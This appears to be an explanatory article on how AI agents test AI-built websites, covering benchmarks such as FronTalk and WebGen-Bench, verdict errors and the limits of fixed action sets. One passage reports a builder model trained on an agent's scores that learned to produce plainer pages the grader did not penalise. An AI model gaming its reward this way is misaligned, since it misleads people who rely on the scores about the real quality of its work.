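# Agent-based web evaluation: fixed action sets, long workflows and the limits of end-to-end validation

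## Testing a website by using it

In agent-based web evaluation, an AI agent tests a website by using it as a visitor would. The agent clicks, types, looks at the result and judges whether the page works. It is a language model running in a loop, which Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, describes as observing an environment, planning, calling tools, updating memory and verifying outcomes. For a web agent, the environment is a browser and the tools are mostly mouse and keyboard operations.

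People want such testers because language models now write whole websites. Someone with no training in programming can describe a site in a few sentences and get one that looks finished, but they have no way to check that it is. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WebTestBench*, argue that the bottleneck in web development has shifted from writing code to testing it. AI companies advertise their models for this work. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model can run quality-assurance checks, install and test software, and troubleshoot problems it sees on screen. A *builder model* is an AI model that writes the website under test, and an *evaluating agent* is a web agent that operates the site to judge it.

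The running example is an invented site, a booking page for a company's meeting rooms, written by a builder model. To choose a slot, the user drags the mouse across a calendar, for example from 10:00 to 11:00. The site holds that slot for ten minutes while the user fills in a form. When the user confirms, a notice appears for three seconds. A second user must not be able to book the same room for an overlapping time, and cancelling a booking frees the room. The overlap rule comes from Kong and colleagues, who use it to illustrate a "latent logical constraint", a rule that a correct site must obey even if the person who ordered the site never stated it.

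### What an agent can read

A page written by a builder model can have faults in its code, its appearance or its behaviour, and a fault in one may not show in the others. The code is the text the model wrote, which the browser renders as a picture on the screen. The behaviour is how the page responds when somebody uses it.

While a page is open, the browser keeps its elements in memory as a tree called the Document Object Model, or DOM. Scripts change this tree as they run, so after five clicks the DOM can differ a good deal from the code as written. Browsers derive a smaller accessibility tree from the DOM, mainly for the screen readers that blind people use. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the subset of DOM elements that matter for displaying the page's contents. The tree gives each element's role (such as link or button), its text, and properties such as whether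 the keyboard can focus on it.

An agent's *observation* is what it receives at each step, which can be a screenshot, the DOM, the accessibility tree or some mixture. WebArena offered all three and numbered every element, so an agent could press "Add to Cart" by giving the button's number instead of guessing its position in pixels. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) drew a numbered box around each interactive element in the screenshot and added the element's text and type in words. *LongWebBench* (2026), which tests generated pages, gives the evaluating model a screenshot and the DOM as text, also with numbered elements.

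Each of these formats leaves something out. Screenshots miss page structure and hidden attributes, as Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) point out in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes an agent's run that ends on a screen of cheap shoes, which looks right. However, the accessibility tree shows that the page is a keyword search instead of the category page, and that it lists prices above the limit.

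Relying on text alone can also lower an agent's success rate. An agent built by He and colleagues completed 59.1% of its tasks with screenshots and 40.1% with only the accessibility tree, although the text version did about as well or slightly better on a few text-heavy sites. Giving a model both kinds of input does not necessarily help. Lù and colleagues had a small model, GPT-4o mini, judge whether recorded runs had succeeded, and measured its precision, the share of runs it judged successful that human experts also judged successful. Precision was 64.5% with the final screenshot, 61.5% with the final accessibility tree and 62.1% with both. These gaps are small and come from one cheap model from 2024, so they are weak evidence about current models.

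### The dropdown that should update the page

None of these observations can show on its own how a page behaves, because each records a single moment and behaviour is a change between moments. *FRONTALK* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI-written web pages, gives the example of a dropdown menu that should update the page when the user selects an option.

Suppose the booking site has a menu for choosing a room, and the calendar should redraw itself to show that room's bookings. A screenshot taken before a room is chosen shows a tidy menu and calendar. A screenshot taken afterwards shows the words "Room B" above some bookings, but a reviewer can't tell from it whether those bookings are for Room B. A reviewer who reads the code may find a function that redraws the calendar and a line that connects it to the menu. The feature can still fail if the script looks for the menu under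 the wrong name, if it runs before the browser has created the menu, or if another script overwrites the calendar just after it is correctly redrawn.

A careful enough reader of the code could catch any of these. Wu and colleagues grant that code analysis is comprehensive in theory, but they object that it may overlook subtle errors that become apparent only in use. A short, direct test is to note Room A's bookings, select Room B, and compare the bookings shown. This needs two observations with an action between them, which neither a screenshot nor a code review provides. For a static requirement, such as the colour of a heading, a screenshot is normally enough.

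### Two jobs, two unknowns

"Web agent evaluation" can refer to two different jobs, and the literature on each borrows freely from the other.

An evaluating agent can test a page that a builder model wrote. The builder's instruction specifies, at least roughly, what the page should do, and the agent checks whether the page does it. According to *InfiniteWeb* (2026), an agent in WebGen-Bench attempts user tasks on 101 generated websites. The verdict is about the page, but it also depends on the evaluating agent's skill. If a drag across a booking calendar selects nothing, the calendar may be broken or the agent may have dragged badly. Kong and colleagues call this "execution bias" and see it as a general weakness of testing with agents.

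In the second job the website already exists and presumably works. A web agent has tried to do something on it, such as booking Room B for Tuesday at ten, and the unknown is whether it managed to. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, put the question as "did the agent actually succeed?" The model that answers is a *trajectory judge*. It reads the *trajectory*, the ordered record of the run. Lù and colleagues write this record as

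o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ

where each o is an observation, each a is an action, and each r is the reasoning the agent gave for that action. Each new observation is what the browser returns after the previous action. Many judges see only a selection of this record, and in the usual arrangement a judge cannot click on anything. If the agent never opened the list of bookings after confirming, the judge has no way to open it now.

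Testing a website and testing an agent overlap somewhat. Agents can fail on existing sites for reasons outside their control, such as login walls, sold-out products and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep bots out). Rosset and colleagues list these factors, and they score how well the agent acted separately from whether the user got what they wanted. Some verifiers also check more than the record of the agent's run. In its online tests, for example, the *VeriCUA* verifier reads the live machine after the agent has finished. Still, a failed booking counts against the page when the website is being tested, and usually against the agent when the agent is being tested.

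### Test cases, oracles and wrong verdicts

A *test case* is one checkable statement about a page, with the operation to perform and the result to expect. Kong and colleagues formalise it as a triple, p = (d, a, e): a description d of what is under test, an action a, and an expected outcome e that settles pass or fail. For the booking site one such triple would be:

- d: cancelling a booking frees the room
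- a: cancel the 10:00 booking, then try to book the same slot again
- e: the calendar shows the slot as free and accepts the new booking

Wu and colleagues break each request to a builder model into atomic test cases. If the request is for "Like" buttons on blog comments, one test case is that every comment has a visible button, and another is that clicking the button raises its counter by one. An evaluator could check the first from a screenshot that shows every comment, but would have to click the button to check the second.

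A test's *horizon* is the number of dependent steps in it. The "Like" test has a short horizon, while the test of the overlap rule has a much longer one. The tester has to book a slot as one user, switch to another account, drag across an overlapping time, fill in the form again and try to confirm. A mistake at any step invalidates the result.

Testing also requires an *oracle*, which is software testers' term for whatever determines if the observed behaviour is correct. The *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing* from ISTQB, the main international body that certifies testers, defines it as a source of expected results to compare with the actual ones. The source may be an existing system, a user manual or a person's specialised knowledge, but it should not be the code. If it were, a booking site's cancel button that does nothing would pass the test, because doing nothing is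 what the code makes it do. In agent-based evaluation the oracle usually has two parts, either of which can be wrong: a written expected result and a model that checks whether the screen matches it.

A *false pass* is a verdict of "works" or "done" when the feature is broken or the task was not done. A *false fail* is the reverse. If the booking site shows its confirmation notice but never saves the booking, an agent that trusts the notice produces a false pass. If the site works but the notice vanishes before the agent's next screenshot, the agent may report that no confirmation appeared, which is a false fail.

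*End-to-end validation* means testing a whole workflow through the user interface, from the first step to the final result. On the booking site, it would cover the drag, the form, the confirmation, the second user's refusal and the cancellation. Some papers use "end-to-end" differently. Kong et al. use it for a tester that starts from the site's original instruction and writes its own list of test cases. He et al. use it for a web agent that finishes a task without human help.

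### "False positive" has two opposite meanings

Most papers report errors as false positives and false negatives, but the meaning of those terms depends on the task. A positive is a bug when researchers are looking for bugs and a success when they are judging trajectories.

| Kind of work | "Positive" means | A "false positive" is | Plain name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug-finding, as in Kong and colleagues | the tester reports a defect | a false alarm about a working feature | false fail |
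| Trajectory judging, as in Lù and colleagues or Rosset and colleagues | the judge accepts the run | a failed run accepted as a success | false pass |

ISTQB follows the bug-finding convention, listing "false-fail result" as a synonym for a false positive and "false-pass result" for a false negative.

The mix-up can reverse a conclusion. *StructAgent* (2026) compares a trajectory judge with human labels on 150 runs and reports 129 agreements, 7 false positives and 14 false negatives. The paper uses the trajectory-judging convention, so the judge wrongly accepted 7 runs and wrongly rejected 14. It was therefore strict, and put the success rate 4.7 percentage points below the human figure. A reader from software testing would think the judge had wrongly rejected 7 runs and wrongly accepted 14, and would conclude that it was lenient.

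The denominators used to calculate error rates also vary. *StructAgent* divides its 7 errors by all 150 runs and gets 4.7%, while Rosset and colleagues divide by the runs that humans marked as failures. If humans had marked half of the 150 runs as failures, the second method would give 9.3% for the same 7 errors.

### Where the method came from

Both jobs grew out of benchmarks for web agents. In 2023 Zhou and colleagues built WebArena, a set of self-hosted sites that included a shop, a forum, a code-hosting platform and a content management system. They wrote 812 tasks for it and used mostly scripted checks to decide whether an agent had completed them. Their best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the tasks, against 78.24% for people. WebVoyager followed in January 2024 with 643 tasks on 15 live websites. He and colleagues could write a stable reference answer for only 22.3% of these tasks,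 so they had people judge the recorded runs. They then had GPT-4V judge them too, and it agreed with the people 85.3% of the time, which made it an early trajectory judge. Wu and colleagues later adapted the WebVoyager agent to test generated pages. By mid-2026 the best WebArena score on Steel.dev's leaderboard had reached 74.3%. On WebVoyager, Rosset and colleagues found that a GPT-5 agent scored 90.6% by the benchmark's own judge and 71.0% by their stricter one. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) had already found that agents' success rates were much lower than those reported on WebVoyager when people judged them on 300 new tasks across 136 websites. WebArena is still in use, partly in repaired form. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) uses WebArena-Verified, a re-release with audited tasks and reference answers, and *Auditing Web Agent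 Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) presents a human review of all 165 tasks in a smaller version.

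## How an evaluating agent runs a test

FronTalk, the benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in January 2026 and revised in August, uses their adapted WebVoyager agent as its tester. It is a good example of how such a test works because the paper includes the agent's full instructions and compares the agent's verdicts with people's.

The benchmark imitates a customer who orders a website bit by bit. Each of its 100 dialogues has ten turns, and in each turn a simulated user asks the builder model for a new feature or a design change. The 1,000 turns have 3,676 test cases in total. To get realistic requests, Wu and colleagues sampled 10,000 pages from a large crawl of the web, grouped them by topic and picked 100 sites by hand. GPT-4o wrote the requests and the test cases. People then deleted 66 of the test cases and edited 2,783 others. In a sample of 224, this raised the share that a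 second annotator considered valid from 90.1% to 94.7%. If the sample is representative, roughly 195 faulty test cases remain, and these would cause errors even for a perfect tester.

The simulated user is also a language model. It adapts each request to the site's current state, for example by changing "the submit button" to "the submit button on the right". In one version of the benchmark, it draws sketches instead of writing. The scores below are for written requests.

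### From the first screenshot to the verdict

The "Like" buttons mentioned earlier come from a dialogue about a personal blog, where the user asks for them in the second turn. The test case for the counter states that the test passes if a click raises the counter by one and fails if the counter stays the same or changes incorrectly.

The evaluating agent runs on GPT-4o. It receives the test case, plus the instructions for building the site as background. A browser renders the files that the builder model wrote, and the run then goes roughly like this (the element numbers are invented):

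1. The agent receives a screenshot of the homepage with a number on every interactive element, and a text list of the same elements. Number 3 is the title of a blog post.
2. The agent writes out some reasoning and one action, "Click [3]". The browser performs the click, and the agent receives a new screenshot and a new list, this time for the page with the post.
3. Comments are at the bottom of the page, so the agent scrolls down. If nobody has commented yet, it types a comment and submits it.
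4. The agent finds a "Like" button, number 7, next to a counter that reads 0, and clicks it.
5. In the next screenshot the counter reads 1, and the agent answers PASS. If the counter still read 0, the agent might try another comment before it answered FAIL.

At every step except the final answer, the agent looks at the page, chooses one action and looks at the result. It has seven actions for operating the page: click, hover, type, select, scroll, go back and upload. It cannot drag, so it could not choose a slot on the booking site's calendar.

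Much of the prompt is meant to prevent particular wrong verdicts. The agent must first check that the feature exists, and fail the test if it does not. If the feature is not on the homepage, the agent must look through menus and links before giving up. It should try several inputs in a search bar, including junk such as "1" or "a". It should not fail a site for having placeholder articles and pictures. Since the builder may have made something different from what the user ordered, the agent must judge by what happens on the page and treat the building instructions only as context.

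These rules are text in a prompt, and the agent can follow them more or less thoroughly. In the "Like" run above, it clicked one button and marked the test as passed, although the test case covers every comment and reply. A more thorough agent would also have clicked "Like" on a reply.

### Tools for looking closely

The numbers on the screenshot cover parts of the page, and a visitor never sees them. Wu and colleagues therefore added three tools that work on stored screenshots and leave the page alone:

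- *ViewRaw* shows an earlier screenshot in high quality and without the numbers.
- *Compare* takes the number of an element and two screenshots. It cuts the element out of both and puts the two cut-outs side by side in a single image.
- *ViewAnimation* shows the frames between one screenshot and the next, also joined into a single image. The agent can ask for the whole window or for one element.

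In the "Like" test, *Compare* would show the counter at 0 beside the counter at 1, which is convenient but hardly necessary. It matters more for a test case such as "the button changes visibly when the mouse is over it", where the change may be a slightly darker blue. *ViewAnimation* is for test cases about movement. For example, the same blog has a panel of featured posts that should change with a smooth transition, and two still pictures can't show whether it does. *ViewAnimation* can only show what the browser recorded, so it depends on when the browser took its pictures.

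### Pass rate and forgetting rate

Let iₜ be the user's request in turn t, C(iₜ) its set of test cases, and oₜ the website as it stands after that turn. PC(o | i), the pass count, is the number of test cases for request i that website o passes. With T turns in a dialogue, the pass rate of the finished site is

pass rate = Σ PC(o_T | iₜ) / Σ |C(iₜ)|, summed over t = 1 to T

Wu and colleagues noticed that builder models often broke old features while they added new ones. In one example a model built a large banner for the homepage in turn 5 and lost it in turn 8, because it kept rewriting the file that holds the site's styles. The forgetting rate measures such losses:

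forgetting rate = 1 − Σ PC(o_T | iₜ) / Σ PC(oₜ | iₜ), both sums over t = 1 to T − 1

The lower sum counts the test cases that passed when the feature was new, and the upper sum counts those that pass at the end. The last turn is left out because no turn follows it.

For example, a dialogue might have three turns with four, three and three test cases. After the first turn, the site passes all four of that turn's test cases. After the second turn, it passes two of that turn's three. The finished site passes three test cases from the first turn, one from the second and all three from the third. Its pass rate is 7/10, or 70%. Its forgetting rate is 1 − (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 33%.

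In this formula, repairs offset losses. If the last rewrite had also fixed the test case that failed in turn 2, the forgetting rate would be 1 − (3 + 2)/6, or 17%, even though the same two features had broken. The rate can be negative if a model repairs more than it breaks. With written requests, it ranged from 4.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 46.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a small open model. GPT-4o's rate was 21.4%.

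### The first-time user

The tester described so far knows which feature to look for and what should happen. That suits a test of correctness, but a site can pass every such test and still be tiresome to use. To test usability, Wu and colleagues have an agent play someone who has never seen the site. They give it the same seven actions but tell it only the site's general purpose. It has to explore, think of something a visitor might want to do, and try to do it.

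In one recorded run on a news site, the agent played a sports video, closed a storm warning, searched for the weather in New York and signed up for news alerts before it reached its step limit. It then wrote a summary of the experience. A second model reads trajectories from two different websites and decides which site was easier to use, or calls it a tie. It considers whether the agent made progress, how much effort that took, how clear the site was, and signs of frustration or ease in the agent's written thoughts. A builder model's usability score is its win rate against a fixed set of sites that GPT-4o made from all ten requests at once, and 50% means a draw.

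The two scores can rank models differently. Claude Sonnet 4 had a lower pass rate than GPT-4o (45.5% against 56.0%) but a higher usability score (60.8% against 55.0%). Wu and colleagues attribute most of the poor usability of weaker models' sites to broken features. Among stronger models, the differences come from design choices that nobody explicitly asked for, such as a confirmation message after the user submits a form.

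### How often the tester agrees with people

Three annotators independently judged 218 test cases. The evaluating agent agreed with them on 80.2% of the cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.589.

Kappa corrects for lucky agreement. Two people who decide by tossing coins will agree half the time. If nearly every feature works, a tester that always answers PASS will agree with people nearly always, without looking at anything. Kappa is

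κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each side answers PASS. A kappa of 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Working backwards from the published figures, pₑ was about 0.518, and (0.802 − 0.518)/(1 − 0.518) gives 0.589. In other words, the agent covered about 59% of the distance between luck and perfect agreement.

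Wu and colleagues ran the same comparison with other kinds of evaluator:

| Evaluator | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 50.4% | 0.009 |
| Model that sees only images of the page | 70.4% | 0.391 |
| Model that reads only the code | 72.5% | 0.421 |
| Agent without the image tools | 80.2% | 0.589 |
| Agent with the image tools | 80.6% | 0.592 |

The headline figures are for the agent *without* the image tools. The tools added 0.4 percentage points, or about one verdict out of 218. On design test cases they added 0.6 points, although the paper's introduction gives that gain as 1.7%. The tools may well help with an occasional hover effect, but these numbers don't show that they make much difference overall.

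Using the site helped. The agent beat the code reader by eight points and accepted broken features less often. The paper reports a false-positive rate (false passes) of 12.2% for the agent and 19.0% for the code reader. I would have expected the agent's lead to be largest on functionality, where behaviour counts most.

The advantage was larger on design (78.4% against 68.9%) than on functionality (83.0% against 76.7%), so part of it must come simply from seeing the page.

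The 80% figure is hard to judge because the paper doesn't report how often the annotators agreed with one another. For comparison, *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Code Generation for Complex Interactive Webpages* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.853 between people and the automatic matcher in its scoring pipeline, but that benchmark has only five types of action and includes only pages on which a reference agent could complete every annotated step. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a stronger tester may well agree with people more often.

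FronTalk's pass rates vary considerably with the model used as the tester. Sites built by Gemini 2.5 Pro had a pass rate of 70.1% when GPT-4o tested them, 61.7% when Gemini 2.5 Pro did, and 56.1% when Qwen2.5-VL-72B did. All three testers ranked the same four builder models in the same order, but those models differed widely in ability. FronTalk's pass rates are therefore better for ranking models than for estimating what share of a site's features work.

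For usability, people and the judging model agreed on 69.3% of 150 pairs, with a kappa of 0.563. This kappa is more lenient than the one for pass rates because Wu and colleagues applied quadratic weights to the three possible answers, so confusing a win with a loss counts four times as much as confusing a win with a tie. The annotators also compared the simulated visitor's recorded trajectories, so their agreement with the model is evidence that it judges those records much as people do, but not that real first-time visitors would prefer the same site.

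### WebGen-Bench and its half marks

*WebGen-Bench* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of agent eight months before FronTalk. (This is a different team from Lù and colleagues, who studied trajectory judges.) The benchmark has 101 requests for whole websites, such as a platform where people list their skills and search for others, and 647 test cases, between four and eleven per request. Of the test cases, 339 concern functions, 186 the display of data and 122 design.

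An agent suits this job because each builder model can lay out its site differently. A fixed script must specify in advance how to find the search button, while an agent can look for it as a person would. *Asuka-Bench* (2026) contrasts WebGen-Bench in this respect with FrontendBench, which uses scripted tests. People could also do the testing, but Lu and colleagues estimate at least a minute per test case, which comes to 10.8 hours and about $378 for one pass through the benchmark. Newer benchmarks increasingly use agents as testers, according to *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (2026).

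For each test case the agent may interact with the site at most 15 times, and if it reaches the limit, a second prompt demands a verdict based on what it has seen so far. It answers YES, PARTIAL or NO, worth 1, 0.5 and 0:

accuracy = (N_yes + 0.5 × N_partial) / N_total

The agent's verdicts matched those of human testers on 86.1%, 90.3% and 94.4% of test cases for sites built by three different models. Lu and colleagues don't report kappa, but a rough estimate from the published share of each verdict, counting sites that would not start as a fourth category, is 0.75 to 0.87. That is well above FronTalk's 0.589, but the sites were also much worse. About two thirds of the verdicts were NO, and it is easy to agree that a feature is missing. Agreement could be lower on today's sites, where more features exist and the question is whether they work properly.

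The best general-purpose model in the original paper, DeepSeek-R1, scored 27.8%. WebGen-LM-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that Lu and colleagues trained for the task, scored 38.2%. In November 2026, Wang, Liu and colleagues published scores for 19 existing models in *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning*. GPT-5.5 led with 59.3%, followed by GLM-5.2 with 57.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 with 57.0%. GPT-5.5 scored 80.3% on the design tests but only 45.7% on the function tests. The tester was still the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model used in 2025, with a limit of 15 interactions, so it may have caused some of the failures.

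In *WebViSE*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in October. Claude Opus 5 scored 56.8%, or 60.05% with added design guidance. Half marks for PARTIAL verdicts account for a large part of the 56.8%. Without the guidance, Opus 5 had 245 test cases marked YES, 245 PARTIAL and 157 NO, so it fully passed only 38%. In the original paper, no model had more than 9% of its test cases marked PARTIAL. The sites may have changed since then, and the tester did change. Sun and colleagues had one model operate the page and another, GPT-5.4, give the verdict.

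Scores from different set-ups are not comparable, even when the benchmark has the same name. Wang and colleagues asked for a single file containing the whole site, while the original benchmark asked for a project of many files. In the original set-up, the software around the builder model also supplied a basic template. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) reports that WebGen-LM-32B, tested without a template, scored below 5% in every category of website.

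### What using the site adds

ACECODER, a method Wu and colleagues propose for building better sites, also tests whether interaction is worth the effort. In each turn, the builder model drafts the site. A critic, which is a web agent running on the same model, then opens the draft and checks every request the user has made so far. The critic never sees the test cases. If it finds faults, it describes them to the builder, which rewrites the site. On a travel site, for instance, the critic reported that the "Add to Itinerary" buttons did nothing, and they worked in the next version.

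With GPT-4o as the builder, the results were:

| Set-up | Pass rate | Forgetting rate | Usability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 56.0% | 21.4% | 55.0% |
| No critic, but all earlier requests repeated in each turn | 62.3% | 6.3% | not reported |
| Critic reads the conversation but can't use the site | 58.8% | −0.8% | 66.3% |
| Critic uses the site, checks only the newest request | 61.2% | 16.1% | 70.0% |
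| ACECODER: critic uses the site, checks all requests | 65.3% | 0.4% | 76.3% |

ACECODER raised the pass rate by 9.3 points. A critic that could not use the site raised it by only 2.8, so interaction seems to account for the other 6.5. But repeating the old requests, with no critic, raised it by 6.3 points and took much less computation. ACECODER's advantage over that method is 3 points, and it needs 55 agent runs per dialogue because it checks one request in the first turn, two in the second and so on.

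Both critics nearly eliminated forgetting, so a critic did not need to use the site to preserve old features. The difference between the critics seems to come from how well new features worked. If each turn has about the same number of test cases and the same success rate, the table implies that about 66% of test cases passed under ACECODER when the feature was new, compared with about 58% with the critic that could not use the site and about 69% without any critic. On this rough estimate, neither critic improved new features. The critic that could use the site lowered their pass rate less, perhaps because it flagged working features less often.

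The GPT-4o result also calls for caution because the critic and the final tester were both GPT-4o, with similar prompts, so the tester would tend to overlook the same faults as the critic. This doesn't apply to Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which acted as its own critic while GPT-4o did the testing. Its pass rate rose from 52.8% to 58.7%, so the gain doesn't come only from a model approving its own work. The much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained only 1.7 points.

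Wu and colleagues also repeated the evaluation five times on 382 test cases. GPT-4o scored 65.1 ± 3.7 without ACECODER and 71.2 ± 2.9 with it. These 95% intervals overlap slightly, between 68.3 and 68.8, although Wu and colleagues say they do not. The improvement is probably still real, because the 6.1-point gap is larger than the combined uncertainty of about 4.7.

Training on an evaluating agent's feedback can also make a builder model worse in some respects. Wang and colleagues trained a builder model using an agent's scores as the reward. Accuracy on WebGen-Bench rose from 48.8% to 52.2%. On a separate set of browser games, the functionality score rose from 56.1 to 60.5, but the appearance score fell from 81.5 to 71.3. The model had learned to produce plainer pages with fewer features, which scored well for interaction and which the agent did not penalise for their looks. Adding a penalty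 for pages that looked clearly worse than a reference screenshot raised the appearance score to above 82.

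## Behaviour that a fixed action set cannot reach

FronTalk's evaluating agent cannot drag across the booking site's calendar because the software between the model and the browser accepts a fixed list of commands that does not include dragging. Using a stronger model would not remove this limit. Other evaluating agents have different command lists, so the actions they cannot perform also differ.

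### What an action set contains

An agent's *action set* is the list of operations it may perform. An exact definition also includes the targets and values that each operation accepts, and what the browser does when the agent uses it. For an agent that picks elements by number, let N(o) be the numbers shown in the current observation o. The clicks available to the agent are then

{click[n] : n ∈ N(o)}

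and the other operations have similar definitions, such as type[n; text]. The set changes from step to step as elements appear and disappear.

WebCatalyst, in which Wang and colleagues trained a builder model on an agent's scores, has a richer action set than most. Its training requests were mostly for browser games, which need held keys and well-timed clicks. An agent can also write a program that operates the browser. *Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write such programs to produce training examples for web agents.

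| Agent | Operations | How it picks a target |
|---|---|---|
| *LongWebBench* | click, enter text, select, scroll | the element's number |
| FronTalk, by Wu and colleagues | click, hover, type, select, scroll, go back, upload | the element's number, or the whole window for scrolling |
| WebCatalyst, by Wang and colleagues | click, hover, mouse move, press a key, key combination, type, wait, terminate | the element's name in the code, its visible text, or page coordinates |
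| Script writer, by Pham-Dinh and colleagues | the mouse and keyboard events that its program sends | any visible element |

Some commands are more limited than their short names suggest. FronTalk's upload command accepts only four placeholder files (a picture, a video, a sound file and a PDF), so its agent could not test a page that imports bookings from a spreadsheet. Its type command handles pressing Enter, but the agent cannot press any other key individually. WebCatalyst's agent can hold down a key or a mouse button for a chosen time and can press two keys together. It also cannot drag, because a held click presses and releases the button at the same point, and the agent can move the mouse only with the button up.

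These gaps are design choices. *LongWebBench* and WebCatalyst both control the browser through Playwright, a Microsoft library with separate commands for pressing, moving and releasing the mouse. Either tester could have given its model a drag action with a few extra lines of code.

### Elements without a number

The rule for numbering elements is a second restriction. In *LongWebBench*, a script searches the DOM for elements that seem interactive. These include standard form controls, elements whose role is "button", and elements that turn the mouse pointer into a hand. The agent can operate only the elements that the script has numbered.

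Such a rule is a guess, based on markup and styling, about which elements respond to the mouse. Pages respond to the mouse through *listeners*, which tell the browser to run a function when, for example, somebody presses the mouse button over a certain element. A script in the page has no standard way to list the listeners that other scripts have attached.

Suppose a builder model makes the booking calendar from plain boxes, attaches one listener to the whole grid, and leaves the mouse pointer as an arrow. A visitor would see a calendar and try it. The agent sees the calendar in its screenshot but cannot click on it, because none of the boxes gets a number. Under the *LongWebBench* prompt, the agent must output FAIL if it cannot find an element or perform an action, so a working calendar fails.

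That verdict is partly justified, because unmarked boxes are also hard for screen readers to recognise as controls, which is a fault in the page. But the test case checks for a different fault, and a builder model that learned from the verdict would look for a bug in its drag code.

*LongWebBench* reduces the problem by telling builder models to put a stable identifier on every control that a task uses. A model that does this will probably also use ordinary buttons and form fields. However, the benchmark therefore tests sites whose builders knew that a machine would operate them, and most people who order a website would not think to mention this.

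WebCatalyst gives its agent a list of at most 40 controls. A calendar that shows seven days of twenty half-hour slots has 140 boxes, so most of them would be missing from the list. The agent can still reach the missing boxes because it can click any point on the page by its coordinates.

### Two calendars with the same record

For some pairs of pages, no evaluating agent with a given action set can tell the working page from the broken one, however good its model is. The argument has three premises:

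1. The verdict depends only on the test case and the evidence gathered during the run.
2. All of that evidence comes from permitted actions, and the agent may take at most h of them.
3. Two pages, one working and one broken, respond identically to every sequence of up to h permitted actions.

The first observation is the same on both pages, so the agent has the same basis for choosing its first action. Both pages respond to that action in the same way, so the second observation is also the same, and this continues until the run ends. The judge therefore receives the same record from both pages and has no basis for different verdicts. If the model chooses partly at random, individual runs may differ, but each possible record has the same probability on both pages.

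If the tester passes such a page with probability p, it passes the broken page with probability p and fails the working page with probability 1 − p. The false-pass and false-fail rates on this pair therefore add up to 1 whatever p is, as they would if the tester tossed a coin. A stricter judge lowers the false-pass rate only by raising the false-fail rate by the same amount.

Suppose the booking site has a calendar where dragging from 10:00 to 11:00 selects the hour, and a copy where a coding error stops the drag from selecting anything. Clicking does nothing on either calendar. FronTalk's agent, which cannot drag, clicks the 10:00 box, sees no change, tries the 11:00 box, hovers over both and answers FAIL. This is correct for the broken calendar but wrong for the working one.

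If a click on either calendar instead selected a single half-hour and opened the booking form, the agent would click the 10:00 box, see it light up and the form appear, and might well answer PASS. That would be correct for the working calendar but a false pass for the broken one, on which nobody could book a full hour.

A tester could avoid both errors by answering "not tested", but FronTalk's agent has to choose between PASS and FAIL. WebCatalyst comes closer to allowing such an answer, because its judge can label each action as, for example, "missed the target", "bad timing", "against the rules of the game" or "correct action, no response". These labels help to separate the tester's mistakes from the page's faults. But they apply only to actions the agent took, and none of them means "the agent had no command for this".

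The third premise is the hardest to satisfy in practice. A coding error that breaks the drag may also stop the rest of the script, so that buttons the agent can click fail too. Builders that get the drag wrong may also make more visible mistakes. A tester can use these signs to guess better than chance, so the argument identifies errors that no judge can rule out but doesn't estimate how common they are.

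However, a real run gathers far less evidence than the argument allows. WebCatalyst's agent has eight turns per page. With 40 controls to click, there are 40⁸ possible sequences of eight clicks, or about 6.6 trillion, and the agent tries one of them. Many pages that some sequence of allowed actions could distinguish will still look the same in a particular run.

Allowing more steps can raise an agent's success rate, but it can't supply an action, such as dragging, that the action set lacks. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) gave a web agent up to 30 steps on 62 WebArena tasks and asked it to check again whenever it reported that it had finished. Its success rate rose from 23% to at least 28%. Using the same computation for longer reasoning, or for a vote among several candidate actions, gained less than three points. Shen and colleagues explain that each new step brings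 in information from the page, while longer thinking only reorganises what the agent already has. The sample is small (five points is about three tasks), and too many rechecks sometimes made the agent replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

### Keys, canvases and second users

Dragging is only one of the gaps. Suppose the booking site also closes its form when the user presses Escape, and cancels a booking when the user holds a button down for one second. It shows the rooms on a floor plan and asks visitors to sign with the mouse. The floor plan and the signature box are *canvases*, areas that a script paints pixel by pixel. The DOM contains a canvas as a single element, with no separate parts for the rooms painted on it. Going by the published command lists, the agents could do the following:

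| Behaviour to test | *LongWebBench* | FronTalk | WebCatalyst | Unrestricted Playwright script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drag across the calendar | no | no | no | yes |
| Press Escape to close the form | no | no | yes | yes |
| Hold a button for one second | no | no | yes | yes |
| Click on one room in the floor plan | only the canvas as a whole | only the canvas as a whole | yes | yes |
| Draw a signature | no | no | single dots | yes |
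| Act as two users at once | no | no | no | yes |

The canvas problem comes from how agents pick targets. A command such as "click element 12" gives no position inside the element. Wang and colleagues added a warning to WebCatalyst's records that if the agent names a canvas without giving coordinates, the click lands in the centre. On the floor plan, that would select whichever room was in the middle. If the test case asked for a different room, the agent would report a fault that doesn't exist. If it asked for the middle room, the agent would pass the floor plan even if no other room worked.

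The last row concerns the overlap rule. An agent with one browser session can test part of it by logging out between the two bookings.

A test of the ten-minute hold, however, needs the first user to still have the form open when the second user tries to take the slot, and logging out might release the hold. The single-session test would also miss a common fault, in which the site checks for clashes when it loads the calendar but not when the user confirms. Two people who open the calendar at the same moment can then both book the room.

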